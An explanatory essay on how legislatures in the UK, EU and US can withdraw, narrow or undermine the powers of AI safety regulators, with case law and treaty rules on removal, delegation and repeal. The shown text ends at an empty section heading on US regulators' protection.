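# Can a legislature take powers back from an AI safety regulator, and what does that do to the regulator's credibility?

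## What an AI safety regulator is, and where its powers come from

An AI safety regulator is a public body with legal authority over companies that build artificial intelligence, especially frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. It may have the power to write safety rules, inspect models, fine companies or stop a release. If a legislature gave the regulator these powers by ordinary statute, the legislature can usually take them back the same way. A company deciding how much to spend on safety considers the rules it will face in three years as well as today's, but a regulator that may lose its powers after an election can promise little about those later rules.

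### Delegating a power to halt a model

Legislatures usually regulate technical industries by delegating, which means giving another body authority to make rules, inspect, fine or halt, within limits the legislature sets. One reason is that technology can change too fast for a legislature to fix the details in an Act. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint position paper from the Tony Blair Institute with contributors from industry, academia and civil society, argued for this reason that a British AI law should leave thresholds, access to models and evaluation methods largely to expert authorities.

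One example is the power to halt the release of a dangerous model. Britain currently has no such power. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists its absence among ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, and the committee wants a new regulator to fill it. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, that regulator could demand independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control.

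Suppose Parliament passed such a law. The Act would name the regulator, define which developers it covers, state the test for a dangerous model and set a penalty for disobedience. The regulator would examine a model, conclude that it met the test and order the developer not to release it. The developer would have to obey, or persuade a court that the regulator had gone beyond the Act. The penalty has to be large to matter to companies of this size. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) describes a bill before the US Congress with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

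Parliament would keep control over the regulator's authority but would never vote on the model itself. It could withdraw that authority by repealing the Act, narrowing the definition to cover fewer developers, suspending the power for two years, or leaving the regulator without the money to employ testers. A power's revocability is how easily a legislature can withdraw it, which depends on whose consent the change needs and how long it takes.

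The committee wants to divide the work further, with ministers, who answer to Parliament, deciding which risks society should accept and the regulator enforcing the resulting limits. Such an Act would create a second way to withdraw powers, because a minister could narrow the regulator's halting power by relaxing the limits, without amending the statute.

### Four legal bases and who can undo them

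A regulator's power can rest on any of four kinds of legal act.

| Legal basis | How the power arises | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive decision | A minister, president or other executive authority sets up a body or assigns it a task | The same authority or its successor, sometimes within a day |
| Ordinary statute | The legislature passes a law | The legislature, by passing another law, with whatever further consent the system requires (in the US, the president's signature or a two-thirds vote of both chambers to override a veto) |
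| Constitution | The constitution itself names the body or its powers | Whoever may amend the constitution, often a legislative supermajority, voters in a referendum, or both |
| Treaty | States agree on the power and ratify the agreement | Usually all the parties together, though a single state may be able to leave |

Whether a body is created by executive decision or by statute affects both its powers and how long it lasts. A government can set up an office, staff it and ask companies to cooperate, but it generally cannot order a private company to stop doing something lawful unless a law authorises the order. English judges settled this principle in 1611, in the *Case of Proclamations*, when they held that the king could not create a new offence without Parliament. An AI body that ministers create on their own authority is therefore easy to abolish and has few powers to take away.

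A constitution or treaty can entrench a power, which means protecting it with a rule that is harder to change than an ordinary statute. The European Central Bank is the usual example. The EU treaties establish its independence, and every member state would have to ratify a treaty change that removed it. None of the AI bodies described below has entrenched powers over AI developers.

### Independence and credibility

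The legal basis of a power does not settle who decides how to use it in practice. Formal independence means legal protection for the decision-makers, such as fixed terms, limits on dismissal and separate funding. Actual independence is how far the regulator decides without direction from politicians or companies. An official with a guaranteed five-year term may still call the minister before every large decision, perhaps hoping for another post. A regulator without these legal protections may go for years without interference because ministers find its work useful.

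Independence is also separate from power. According to the Tony Blair Institute paper, the National Data Guardian, a British office that issues guidance on health and care data, is independent of the health department by statute but has no regulatory powers. The same paper says the government meant to make the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation independent but never did, and asserts that this made the centre less effective.

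Credibility is the degree to which others expect a regulator to use its powers as announced, now and later. People who call a regulator credible may mean different things. They may mean durability, the expectation that the regulator will still have its powers when it needs to use them. A developer planning a release two years away has more reason to pay for expensive containment today if it thinks someone will be able to block the release then. They may instead mean resolve, the expectation that the regulator will use its powers even against a company that employs thousands of people or runs the government's own software. A regulator can hold the power to halt such a company for decades and never use it. Or they may mean restraint, the expectation that the regulator will not abuse its position, for example by punishing a critic or leaking what a company disclosed in confidence.

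Restraint on a regulator matters to developers, and it also affects how much a government learns about dangerous models. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, an essay that argues for a British regulator, Ritchie takes seriously the objection that companies would tell government testers less if a regulator could use the information against them. Ritchie proposes keeping the testers and the regulator in separate bodies, with strict limits on what passes between them. The Commons committee also wants the new regulator to be distinct from the existing testing institute.

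These expectations can conflict. If a legislature can remove a power in a week, a developer has little reason to count on that power lasting. But the developer may also find this reassuring if it fears the power will be abused.

### The EU and US bodies in late 2026

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest powers of the three main Western AI bodies. The Commission set up the Office by its own decision in January 2024, inside the directorate that handles digital policy, but the powers come from the EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) adopted later that year. Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust this work to the Office. The Commission may demand documents, evaluate a model, and require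 the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These enforcement powers date from August 2026. That month, ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns* contrasted the Act's new duties on testing and transparency with Britain's lighter approach.

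Different bodies can undo each layer. The Commission could reorganise the Office by itself, because Article 88 expressly preserves the Commission's power over its own internal organisation. Only the Parliament and the Council, acting on a Commission proposal, can amend the enforcement powers, although a separate clause lets either of them revoke the Commission's authority to supplement the Act. The Commission's own existence rests on the EU treaties. The Office therefore has real powers behind it but almost no formal independence of its own, and it is protected from national governments only to the extent that the Commission is.

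The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, which the department announced after President Biden issued an executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute and gave it a new mission that put more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. Congress did not pass legislation for any of these steps. CAISI works with developers through voluntary agreements to test their models.

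The federal government's newest arrangement with the industry is also voluntary. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal and external safety audits. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the president has encouraged "self-policing". In December, advocates and some industry leaders were still urging Congress to intervene.

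A government can have considerable leverage over AI companies even where its AI safety body has none. Ritchie describes how, after Anthropic released its model Fable, the US government blocked people outside America from using it.

### Britain's institute without statutory powers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests frontier models, often before release, and advises the government on what it finds. The Commons committee calls it an internationally recognised centre of expertise but says it "is not a regulator". AISI can warn the company and the government about a model, but it cannot make either of them act. According to the committee, voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to a new model nor disclosure of an incident, and it leaves open what happens when AISI thinks a model is unsafe and the company disagrees.

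Parliament therefore has no regulatory power to withdraw from AISI. No Act established the institute, so ministers can alter or abolish it without legislation. In July 2026, on his first day as prime minister, Andy Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the institute. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* announced that responsibility for AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. At the end of November, the institute published de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, on a web page whose footer still listed the institute under the abolished department.

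The move may well have raised the institute's standing, since it now sits close to the prime minister. But Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports a warning from AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, that civil servants leave when there are random reorganisations. Such departures matter more for AISI than for a body with legal powers, because the committee names only access to talent and the voluntary cooperation of companies as supports for AISI's work so far.

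The cooperation proved fragile for a reason outside British control. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the US from accessing frontier models, and that AISI had resumed its tests by October 2026, including tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British statute might not have prevented the interruption, since most frontier developers are American, but it would at least have let Britain make a legal demand of any company that wanted to sell there.

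The government funds AISI through its budget. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports an additional £120 million for the institute in the package announced before the October 2026 Budget. Parliament has some say because it approves public spending, but it votes on estimates that ministers draw up.

### Whether Britain has promised a bill

The governing Labour Party did, in effect, promise such a regulator before it took office. Its 2024 manifesto, which Ritchie quotes, committed it to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". According to the Tony Blair Institute, press reports that year said the government was planning a bill to turn the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law and make AISI an arm's-length body, at some distance from ministers. No such bill followed. In September 2025 a minister, asked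 about an independent AI regulator, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

The change of prime minister did not bring a firm commitment either. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported no movement on a dedicated AI bill in September 2026 and said the government had rejected an emergency "kill switch" for AI models. Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, had introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligent AI, but it lacked the government support that such bills normally need to pass. Narayan (2026), the AI minister's letter to the committee's chair that month, said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

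In October Kanishka Narayan went a little further, saying "We will legislate wherever necessary" in a speech covered in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, replied that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

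A week after the speech, the government did propose a limited power, through an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Accounts of its reach differ. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen, with detailed rules and consultation to follow. Miller, in *Cyber security*, written after MPs had debated the bill, also describes a power to gather information, which applies after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked the minister for an example of such an incident, he said he might have to write to her. On either of the narrower readings,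 the clause falls well short of a power to halt a release.

The committee published its call for a full AI Safety and Security Bill on 18 November. Twelve days later Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked AI companies to be transparent and to work with AISI, announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and said he would seek an international compact on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Neither the request to the companies nor the Cabinet committee needed a vote in Parliament, and a later prime minister could drop both without one.

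## How a legislature takes delegated powers back

A legislature can repeal or narrow an Act, or cut the regulator's funding. It can also close the body that holds a power, cancel a single rule, let the power expire, or repeatedly delay its start date. Some of these need a vote of the whole legislature, while others need only a minister's signature. Some can also leave the regulator with its legal powers but nobody to use them.

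### Seven routes

The British regulator imagined earlier has a statutory power to halt the release of a dangerous AI model. Parliament could repeal that power by passing an Act that cancels the section that created it. The Act would need a majority of those voting in the House of Commons and in the House of Lords, followed by royal assent, which is a formality. The regulator could then no longer order a halt. A company that had defied an order before the repeal would still owe its penalty, because the Interpretation Act 1978 preserves liabilities from the old law unless the new Act provides otherwise.

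A narrowing amendment needs the same votes but may attract less attention. Parliament would keep the halting power but change a definition, for example by raising the computing-power threshold above which the Act covers a developer. The regulator would keep its name and staff but oversee fewer companies. The EU did something similar in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of changes to the AI Act, tightened the definition of a "safety component", which partly determines whether an AI system counts as high-risk. Systems that only assist users, automate tasks or improve performance now fall outside the definition.

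When a legislature abolishes a regulator, the regulator's powers may pass to someone else. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, Parliament replaced the Financial Services Authority, and in 2013 the new Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took over policing how financial firms behave. If Parliament abolished an AI regulator and gave the halting power to a minister, a politician would decide when to use it. Abolishing or merging a regulator usually requires legislation, according to *Parliament and regulators* (Gill, Bishop and Parris, 2024), a report for the Institute for Government.

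A funding cut can weaken a regulator while leaving its legal powers in place. Gill and colleagues explain that government departments generally set the budgets of the regulators they sponsor. Ministers can therefore cut a regulator's funding without asking Parliament to debate its powers. Some regulators, including the rail regulator and the FCA, avoid this problem by charging the industry fees. Howell, in *The Post-Brexit Accountability of the Financial Conduct Authority*, prefers fees to government money on balance, but warns that they can make a regulator dependent on the firms it regulates and leave it short of money in a downturn. Both risks would probably be greater in AI, where a handful of companies might pay most of the fees.

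In Britain, Parliament's ability to cancel a single rule depends on the rule's legal form. Ministers make most of their rules as statutory instruments, and either House can annul many of these by a vote within 40 days, though it very rarely does. The FCA writes its own rulebook, and Parliament has no equivalent right to annul the rules in it. The US Congress has a special procedure for cancelling agency rules. A regulator whose rule is cancelled keeps the power it used to make the rule and can write another.

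An expiry date, or sunset clause, means that the people who want to keep the halting power must assemble a majority, rather than the people who want to remove it. If Parliament is busy or divided, the power lapses without anyone voting against it.

A power that has not yet started can be postponed. British Acts often let a minister choose when a section comes into force, and the minister may never set a date. The Digital Economy Act 2017, for example, provided for a regulator that could make internet providers block pornography sites that failed to check users' ages. The government gave the job to the British Board of Film Classification in 2018, then announced in October 2019 that it would not bring the provisions into force. That decision needed no vote in Parliament. The EU's AI Act sets its own starting dates, so postponing the duties for high-risk systems in 2026 required an amendment.

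### Why one Parliament cannot bind the next

Parliament cannot make an AI regulator permanent by declaring that no future Parliament may repeal the Act that created it. Under the doctrine of parliamentary sovereignty, Parliament can make or unmake any law, and no court may strike down an Act. If the Parliament of 2027 could pass an unrepealable Act, the Parliament of 2030 would be unable to repeal it and so would no longer be sovereign.

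The courts have followed this reasoning even where Parliament tried to protect an earlier law. An Act of 1919 on compensation for compulsory purchase provided that inconsistent provisions in other Acts would have no effect. In 1925 Parliament passed a housing Act with different terms, and in *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health* (1934) the Court of Appeal applied the later Act, although Parliament had never repealed the 1919 provision by name. For some statutes of constitutional importance, judges now require Parliament to make any repeal clear. A government that wants to abolish a regulator can easily meet that requirement by drafting the repeal in clear terms.

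Requiring a special majority is no more reliable. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 allowed an early general election if two-thirds of all MPs voted for one. In October 2019 Boris Johnson's government asked for an election and won the vote by 299 to 70, far short of the 434 votes it needed. The next day it introduced a short bill that set an election date and needed only an ordinary majority. The bill passed the Commons that day and became law two days later. Parliament could well use an ordinary Act to bypass a two-thirds rule protecting an AI regulator. In a 2005 case about the ban on hunting with dogs, some judges suggested that Parliament might be able to bind itself to a special procedure, but no British court has yet refused to apply a later Act on that ground.

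Withdrawing powers still faces practical obstacles. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year before the Commons can pass them alone, and a controversial repeal takes up parliamentary time that ministers may want for something else. But a government with a Commons majority largely controls that time, so ministers usually decide whether Parliament considers a withdrawal at all.

MPs give many regulators little attention. Gill and colleagues counted 116 regulators and checked how often each appeared before select committees between December 2019 and March 2024. Only 35 had attended a routine hearing about their work as a whole, and another 35 had not appeared at all. The FCA gave evidence 36 times and the Office for Nuclear Regulation twice. An AI regulator would probably attract more interest than most, at least at first. Still, the count suggests that Parliament could one day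 vote to narrow a safety regulator's powers after barely examining how it had used them.

### Abolition by ministerial order

Parliament can also authorise ministers to abolish public bodies. Under section 1 of the *Public Bodies Act 2011*, a minister "may by order abolish a body or office specified in Schedule 1". Lawyers call this a Henry VIII power, after the king who wanted his proclamations to have the force of law. Such a power lets a minister amend or repeal an Act of Parliament without a new Act.

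The Act came out of a 2010 review in which departments examined more than 900 public bodies. According to the UK Government's *Post Legislative Scrutiny of Public Bodies Act 2011*, the government planned to abolish 199 of them, merge 120 and substantially reform 176. The Cabinet Office's explanatory notes to the Act, *Public Bodies Act 2011* (2011), set out the powers it gave ministers. For bodies listed in the relevant schedules, ministers could order abolition or a merger, change how a body was governed, alter its funding with the Treasury's consent, or modify and transfer its functions. By modifying or transferring functions, a minister could have removed one power from a regulator and left the others in place.

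Parliament required a minister to consult, wait at least 12 weeks from the start of the consultation before presenting a draft order, and then win a vote in both Houses. Either House could insist on a longer scrutiny period of 60 days. Some functions had to remain independent of ministers. An order also could not remove a "necessary protection", but the Cabinet Office notes make clear that the test was whether the minister considered the protection necessary, which makes it a weaker safeguard for a safety regulator than the wording suggests.

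The power turned out to be less useful than the government had expected. Blackwell (2017), in *'Bonfire of the quangos' legislation fizzles out*, reports that Parliament spent 14 months on the bill and that the final schedules listed 285 bodies. ("Quangos" are public bodies that work at some distance from ministers.) The government planned 58 orders and presented 31, affecting 53 of the listed bodies. Orders took just over three months on average to get through Parliament, quicker than a bill, but the one abolishing the Administrative Justice and Tribunals Council took eight. The government dropped its planned order for the Agricultural Wages Board and used another available Act to abolish it. Ministers told a Lords committee that their aim was to reform the bodies and that the legal route was secondary.

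The abolition power had its own sunset clause. Each entry in the schedules lasted five years, and all of them lapsed on 14 February 2017. Only further primary legislation could add a body to the schedules or keep it there longer (UK Parliament, 2011). Ministers therefore could not use the Act against an AI regulator created now. They would need a new Act, unless the regulator's founding Act contained a Henry VIII power of its own. Such a clause is worth looking for in a future AI Safety and Security Bill, because it could let ministers redefine the companies covered or remove functions by order.

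When Blackwell was writing, ministers could still use a much slower alternative, a 2006 Act that lets them remove regulatory burdens from existing statutes by order. An order could take 11 to 18 months to complete, and ministers had presented only 32 in about ten years.

### Pressure that leaves the powers in place

Ministers often do not need to withdraw a power if they can influence how the regulator uses it. The FCA is a useful test because its legal protection is fairly strong. It is an independent company, does not act on behalf of the Crown, and takes no money from the government. Even so, as Howell explains, it must have regard to Treasury recommendations about government policy when it considers how to pursue its objectives. The FCA may reject these recommendations after considering them.

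Parliament can have a similar effect by changing the objectives themselves. When the government was preparing to add "growth and international competitiveness" to the FCA's objectives, Howell warned that this could mean a return to the lighter regulation that preceded the financial crisis. Parliament made the change in 2023. An equivalent change for an AI regulator would leave the halting power untouched, but officials would have to consider how using it would affect the competitiveness of British AI companies.

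The Treasury also has influence through appointments. It appoints the FCA's chair and chief executive and sets their terms of service. The statute lists the grounds for dismissing a board member, which protects members during their terms but does not protect a chief executive who wants another term. In 2015 the Treasury did not renew the contract of Martin Wheatley, the chief executive, who had imposed record penalties on financial firms. It needed neither a vote nor a legal ground to do this. Howell describes a perception at the time that Wheatley had been heavy-handed, and the decision raised questions about the FCA's independence, but neither proves that the Treasury removed him because of the penalties. In 2021 the FCA's chair, Charles Randell, announced that he would leave before the end of his first term, and it is unclear whether the government had wanted him to stay.

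The FCA had the same powers after Wheatley left as before, but a new chief executive might reasonably have concluded that imposing large fines would harm their career. The law protects the Governor of the Bank of England from this kind of pressure by limiting them to one term. For most regulators, ministers appoint the chair and some other board members.

### Revoking the power to update the AI Act

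In the EU, the easiest powers to withdraw are those to adopt delegated acts, by which the Commission supplements or amends less essential parts of a law. One of these powers covers the AI Act's threshold for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers of such models must do more to assess and reduce risks. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adjust the threshold by delegated act when necessary to keep up with the technology.

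Article 290 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) sets the rules for delegating this kind of power. The legislature must keep the essential elements of a law and define the objectives, content, scope and duration of anything it delegates. It may also allow either the Parliament or the Council to revoke the delegation, and it may provide that a delegated act takes effect only if neither objects within a set period.

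Under Article 97 of the AI Act, as amended in 2026, either the European Parliament or the Council may revoke a delegation of power to the Commission "at any time", without the other's agreement or a proposal from the Commission. The delegation ends the day after the decision appears in the EU's Official Journal, or on a later date specified in the decision. Neither institution has to wait for the Commission to misuse the power, and according to the Council's *Implementing and delegated acts*, they can revoke a delegation before the Commission has presented any act under it.

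Revoking a delegation requires fairly high majorities. In the Parliament, Article 290 requires a majority of all members, currently 361 of 720, so an absence has the same effect as a vote to keep the delegation. The Council needs a qualified majority, which on a Commission proposal means 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Without such a proposal, the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* gives a higher requirement of 20 states with the same share of the population, so eight states can block a revocation. EU Reporter cited the same figure in 2022 for a Council objection to a delegated act, and Article 290 applies the same majority rule to objections and revocations.

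That 2022 case shows how hard the threshold can be to reach. The Commission had used a delegated act to include some gas and nuclear energy in the EU's list of sustainable investments, which many members of the Parliament opposed. Their objection fell 75 votes short of the absolute majority, according to the Club of Rome's *Large number of MEPs object to the inclusion of gas and nuclear*. More members voted against the objection than for it. The European Commission (2022) recorded that the scrutiny period had ended in July with no objection from the Parliament or the Council.

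If the Parliament did find 361 votes to revoke the power over the compute threshold, any delegated act already in force would remain valid. If the Commission had by then raised the threshold to 10²⁶, it would stay there until the AI Act itself was amended. The threshold would gradually become a worse measure of danger, because it would cover ordinary models as computing grew cheaper and miss efficient ones. The largest developers would remain under supervision, and the Commission could partly make up for the outdated threshold by using Article 52 to designate individual models below it as posing systemic risk.

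The Parliament and Council also have two milder options. They can object to a single delegated act without ending the delegation. Article 97 gives them three months to do this, and either can extend the period by another three. They can also prevent the delegation's renewal. The power over the threshold lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews for another five, unless the Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end. Their first opportunity to do so therefore closes around the beginning of May 2029. Unlike a power under a British sunset clause, this one continues if the legislature does nothing.

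Withdrawing a delegation can sometimes prevent regulation from being weakened. The omnibus gave the Commission a new power to limit some of the AI Act's requirements for products where other EU laws already give equivalent protection. If the Parliament thought the Commission was using this power to exempt too much, it could revoke the delegation and keep the stricter rules.

### Amending the Commission's enforcement powers

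The AI Act itself gives the Commission its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. Article 97 lists the delegated powers that the Parliament or the Council can revoke, and the enforcement powers are not among them. Removing them would require amending the Act, which the Parliament and the Council can do only on a proposal from the Commission.

The Parliament and the Council can each ask the Commission for a proposal, but the Commission may decline if it gives reasons. Once there is a proposal, the Parliament and the Council must agree on the same text, and for much of the process the Council can change the proposal against the Commission's wishes only if the member states are unanimous. The Commission can also withdraw its proposal before the Council has acted, within limits set by the EU's Court of Justice. Taking away the Commission's enforcement powers therefore needs the consent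 of three bodies, including the Commission itself. Revoking a delegation needs the consent of only one, either the Parliament or the Council, which is the main reason it is easier.

If the Commission wants the change, the Council can adopt an amendment with 15 states instead of 20, and the Parliament needs only a majority of the votes cast at first reading. A Commission that had lost its enthusiasm for regulating AI could therefore weaken its own enforcement powers more easily than its opponents could revoke the power over the threshold. So the protection depends heavily on the Commission's willingness to defend its powers.

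In 2026 an amendment to the EU's AI Act enlarged the AI Office's powers. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act* (2026), a marked-up version of the law, dates the Commission's omnibus proposal to 19 November 2025. The Council of the European Union's *Position of the European Parliament adopted at first reading* (2026) dates the Parliament's vote to 16 June. The Council agreed on 29 June, and the final text is dated 8 July, less than eight months after the proposal, which was quick for the EU. The amendment gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office may inspect business premises in the EU and impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate. The amendment also delayed and narrowed some duties, so a single law can strengthen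 a regulator while reducing what it has to enforce.

Most of the Office's funding still comes from outside the Office. It can reclaim its costs from companies that break the rules, but fines go into the EU's general budget.

### Consent and speed compared

| Route | UK: consent needed | UK: typical speed | EU: consent needed under the AI Act | EU: typical speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal or narrowing amendment | Both Houses, or the Commons alone after the Lords' delay | Months, or days if the government hurries | Commission proposal, then Parliament and Council | Often more than a year; under eight months for the 2026 omnibus |
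| Revoking a rule-making power | As for repeal | As for repeal | Parliament (361 members) or Council (20 states with 65 per cent of the population) | Takes effect the day after publication |
| Abolishing the body | Usually a new Act | Months; just over three on average for orders under the Public Bodies Act | The Commission can reorganise the AI Office, but keeps the powers itself | Up to the Commission |
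| Funding cut | Sponsoring department, within estimates that Parliament approves | Each annual budget | Parliament and Council for the EU budget; the Commission for the Office's share | Each annual budget |
| Cancelling a single rule | Either House, if the rule is a statutory instrument open to annulment | Within 40 days | Parliament or Council, by the same majorities as for revocation | Within three months, or six if extended |
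| Expiry | None, if the Act has a sunset clause | On the date in the Act | Parliament or Council must oppose renewal of the delegation | Every five years |
| Postponing the start | A minister, if the Act leaves the date open | Immediate | An amendment to the Act | As for amendment |

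## The United States: a President who can dismiss the regulator and veto the withdrawal

Congress can take a power away from a federal regulator only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Since June 2026 the president can probably also dismiss the heads of most federal regulators for any reason. If Congress created an AI safety regulator that could halt a model, a president might take only days to stop it from using that power, while Congress might need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to take the power away.

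### Why Congress needs the president's signature

For about 50 years Congress used the legislative veto. Congress would give an agency a power but reserve the right to cancel particular uses of it, often by a vote of one chamber, without the president's approval. The EU's rule that either the Parliament or the Council may object to a delegated act works in much the same way.

The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and the immigration authorities had suspended his deportation under a power that Congress had given the attorney general. The House of Representatives then voted to reverse the suspension. The Court held that this vote changed Chadha's legal rights and so amounted to legislation, which both chambers must pass and then present to the president. Congress and successive presidents had adopted nearly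 300 legislative vetoes, as the Court recalled in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), but the justices in *Chadha* treated their widespread use as a reason to examine them more closely.

Congress therefore could not give an AI regulator the power to order halts and also let the House alone cancel a particular halt, or the Senate alone end the power. Either step would take a new law, signed by the president or passed over a veto.

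### Dismissing a commissioner without a reason

Congress had long tried to make some regulators more independent of the president through for-cause protection, which lets a president dismiss an official only for stated reasons. The model was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. It has five commissioners with seven-year terms, no more than three of them from one party. Under the 1914 Act that created it, a president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

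Franklin Roosevelt ignored that rule when he dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner he had inherited from Herbert Hoover. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), reasoning that the FTC exercised no executive power and mainly assisted Congress and the courts, so Congress could protect the agency's commissioners from dismissal by the president. Over the following decades, Congress created dozens of commissions on the same pattern.

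In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the district court. In the Supreme Court she argued that the 1935 decision settled her case, that Congress had relied on it when designing agencies, and that judges should respect a reasonable decision by Congress to limit the grounds for dismissal. The administration argued that such limits unconstitutionally restrained the president's authority over the executive branch.

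On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled six to three for Trump. Chief Justice Roberts began from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single president. A president cannot carry out the laws alone, so other officials exercise his power for him. Roberts reasoned that voters can hold the president responsible for what those officials do only if he can remove the ones he does not trust. Roberts cited debates of the first Congress in 1789 and a 1926 decision about a dismissed postmaster in support.

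The FTC makes binding rules, investigates companies and judges them in its own proceedings, and sues them in federal court for penalties and other remedies. Roberts classed all of this as executive power and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. He rejected Slaughter's proposed reasonableness test because he thought it would let Congress take control of whole departments away from the president.

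The Court did not define the limits of executive power, and it left open whether Congress may protect the Federal Reserve or the judges of specialist courts, such as the Tax Court, from dismissal. The position of "inferior officers", whom agency heads appoint and supervise, is also uncertain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

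Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, disputed the history and argued that the Constitution leaves room for other values, such as stability and impartiality. Her practical argument, which matters most for an AI regulator, was that Congress had combined several safeguards and the others would fail without for-cause protection. A president can evade a rule requiring members from both parties by dismissing everyone from the other party, and can end a seven-year term at any time. By the time of the ruling, the FTC was down to two commissioners. Sotomayor expected the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Chemical Safety Board and the Consumer Product Safety Commission to come under the president's control as well.

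The product safety commission had lost three members a year earlier. Trump removed them, a district court reinstated them, and on 23 July 2025 the Supreme Court suspended that judgment (SCOTUSblog, *Trump v. Boyle*). The Court acknowledged in *Trump v. Boyle* (2025) that interim orders do not settle the merits of a case, but the commission had to work without those members for the 11 months before the justices decided the constitutional question. An AI regulator could face the same delay during a dispute over a dangerous model, and a developer can release a model in far less time.

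Presidents have sometimes left regulators alone even when no law required it. Justice Gorsuch noted in a concurring opinion that members of the Securities and Exchange Commission had no formal protection from dismissal in their statute, yet the commission had generally been independent in practice. Future presidents could show the same restraint towards an AI regulator, but a developer would have to judge how likely that was for each new president.

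### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court ruled the other way about the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump announced he was dismissing one of them, Lisa Cook, whose term ran to 2038, over allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage agreements. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the bank's 111-year history. Cook sued, and a district court let her stay in office while the case continued.

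In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled only on that temporary order, refusing by five votes to four to suspend it. The majority held that Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence against her, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, and that Trump had not given her these. It did not decide whether the allegations were true or would justify her removal. It did say that "cause" sets a substantial threshold, which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to a governor's duties. Otherwise a president could use any past misstep as a pretext for removal, and every governor would know this when voting on interest rates.

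The majority also held that the protection itself was constitutional, although the government had not challenged it. Justice Thomas had raised the question in his dissent, and Roberts answered that the first Congress chartered a national bank in 1791 and a later one chartered a second in 1816. Private stockholders chose most of the directors of both banks, because the founding generation did not want politicians to manipulate the currency. In the majority's view, the Federal Reserve continues that tradition.

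The exception looks secure for now, but only Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. Justice Barrett, who had voted against Slaughter, dissented in Cook's case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), she saw "serious tension" between the two rulings and thought the constitutional question needed more than a few paragraphs.

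### An AI regulator's claim to the same protection

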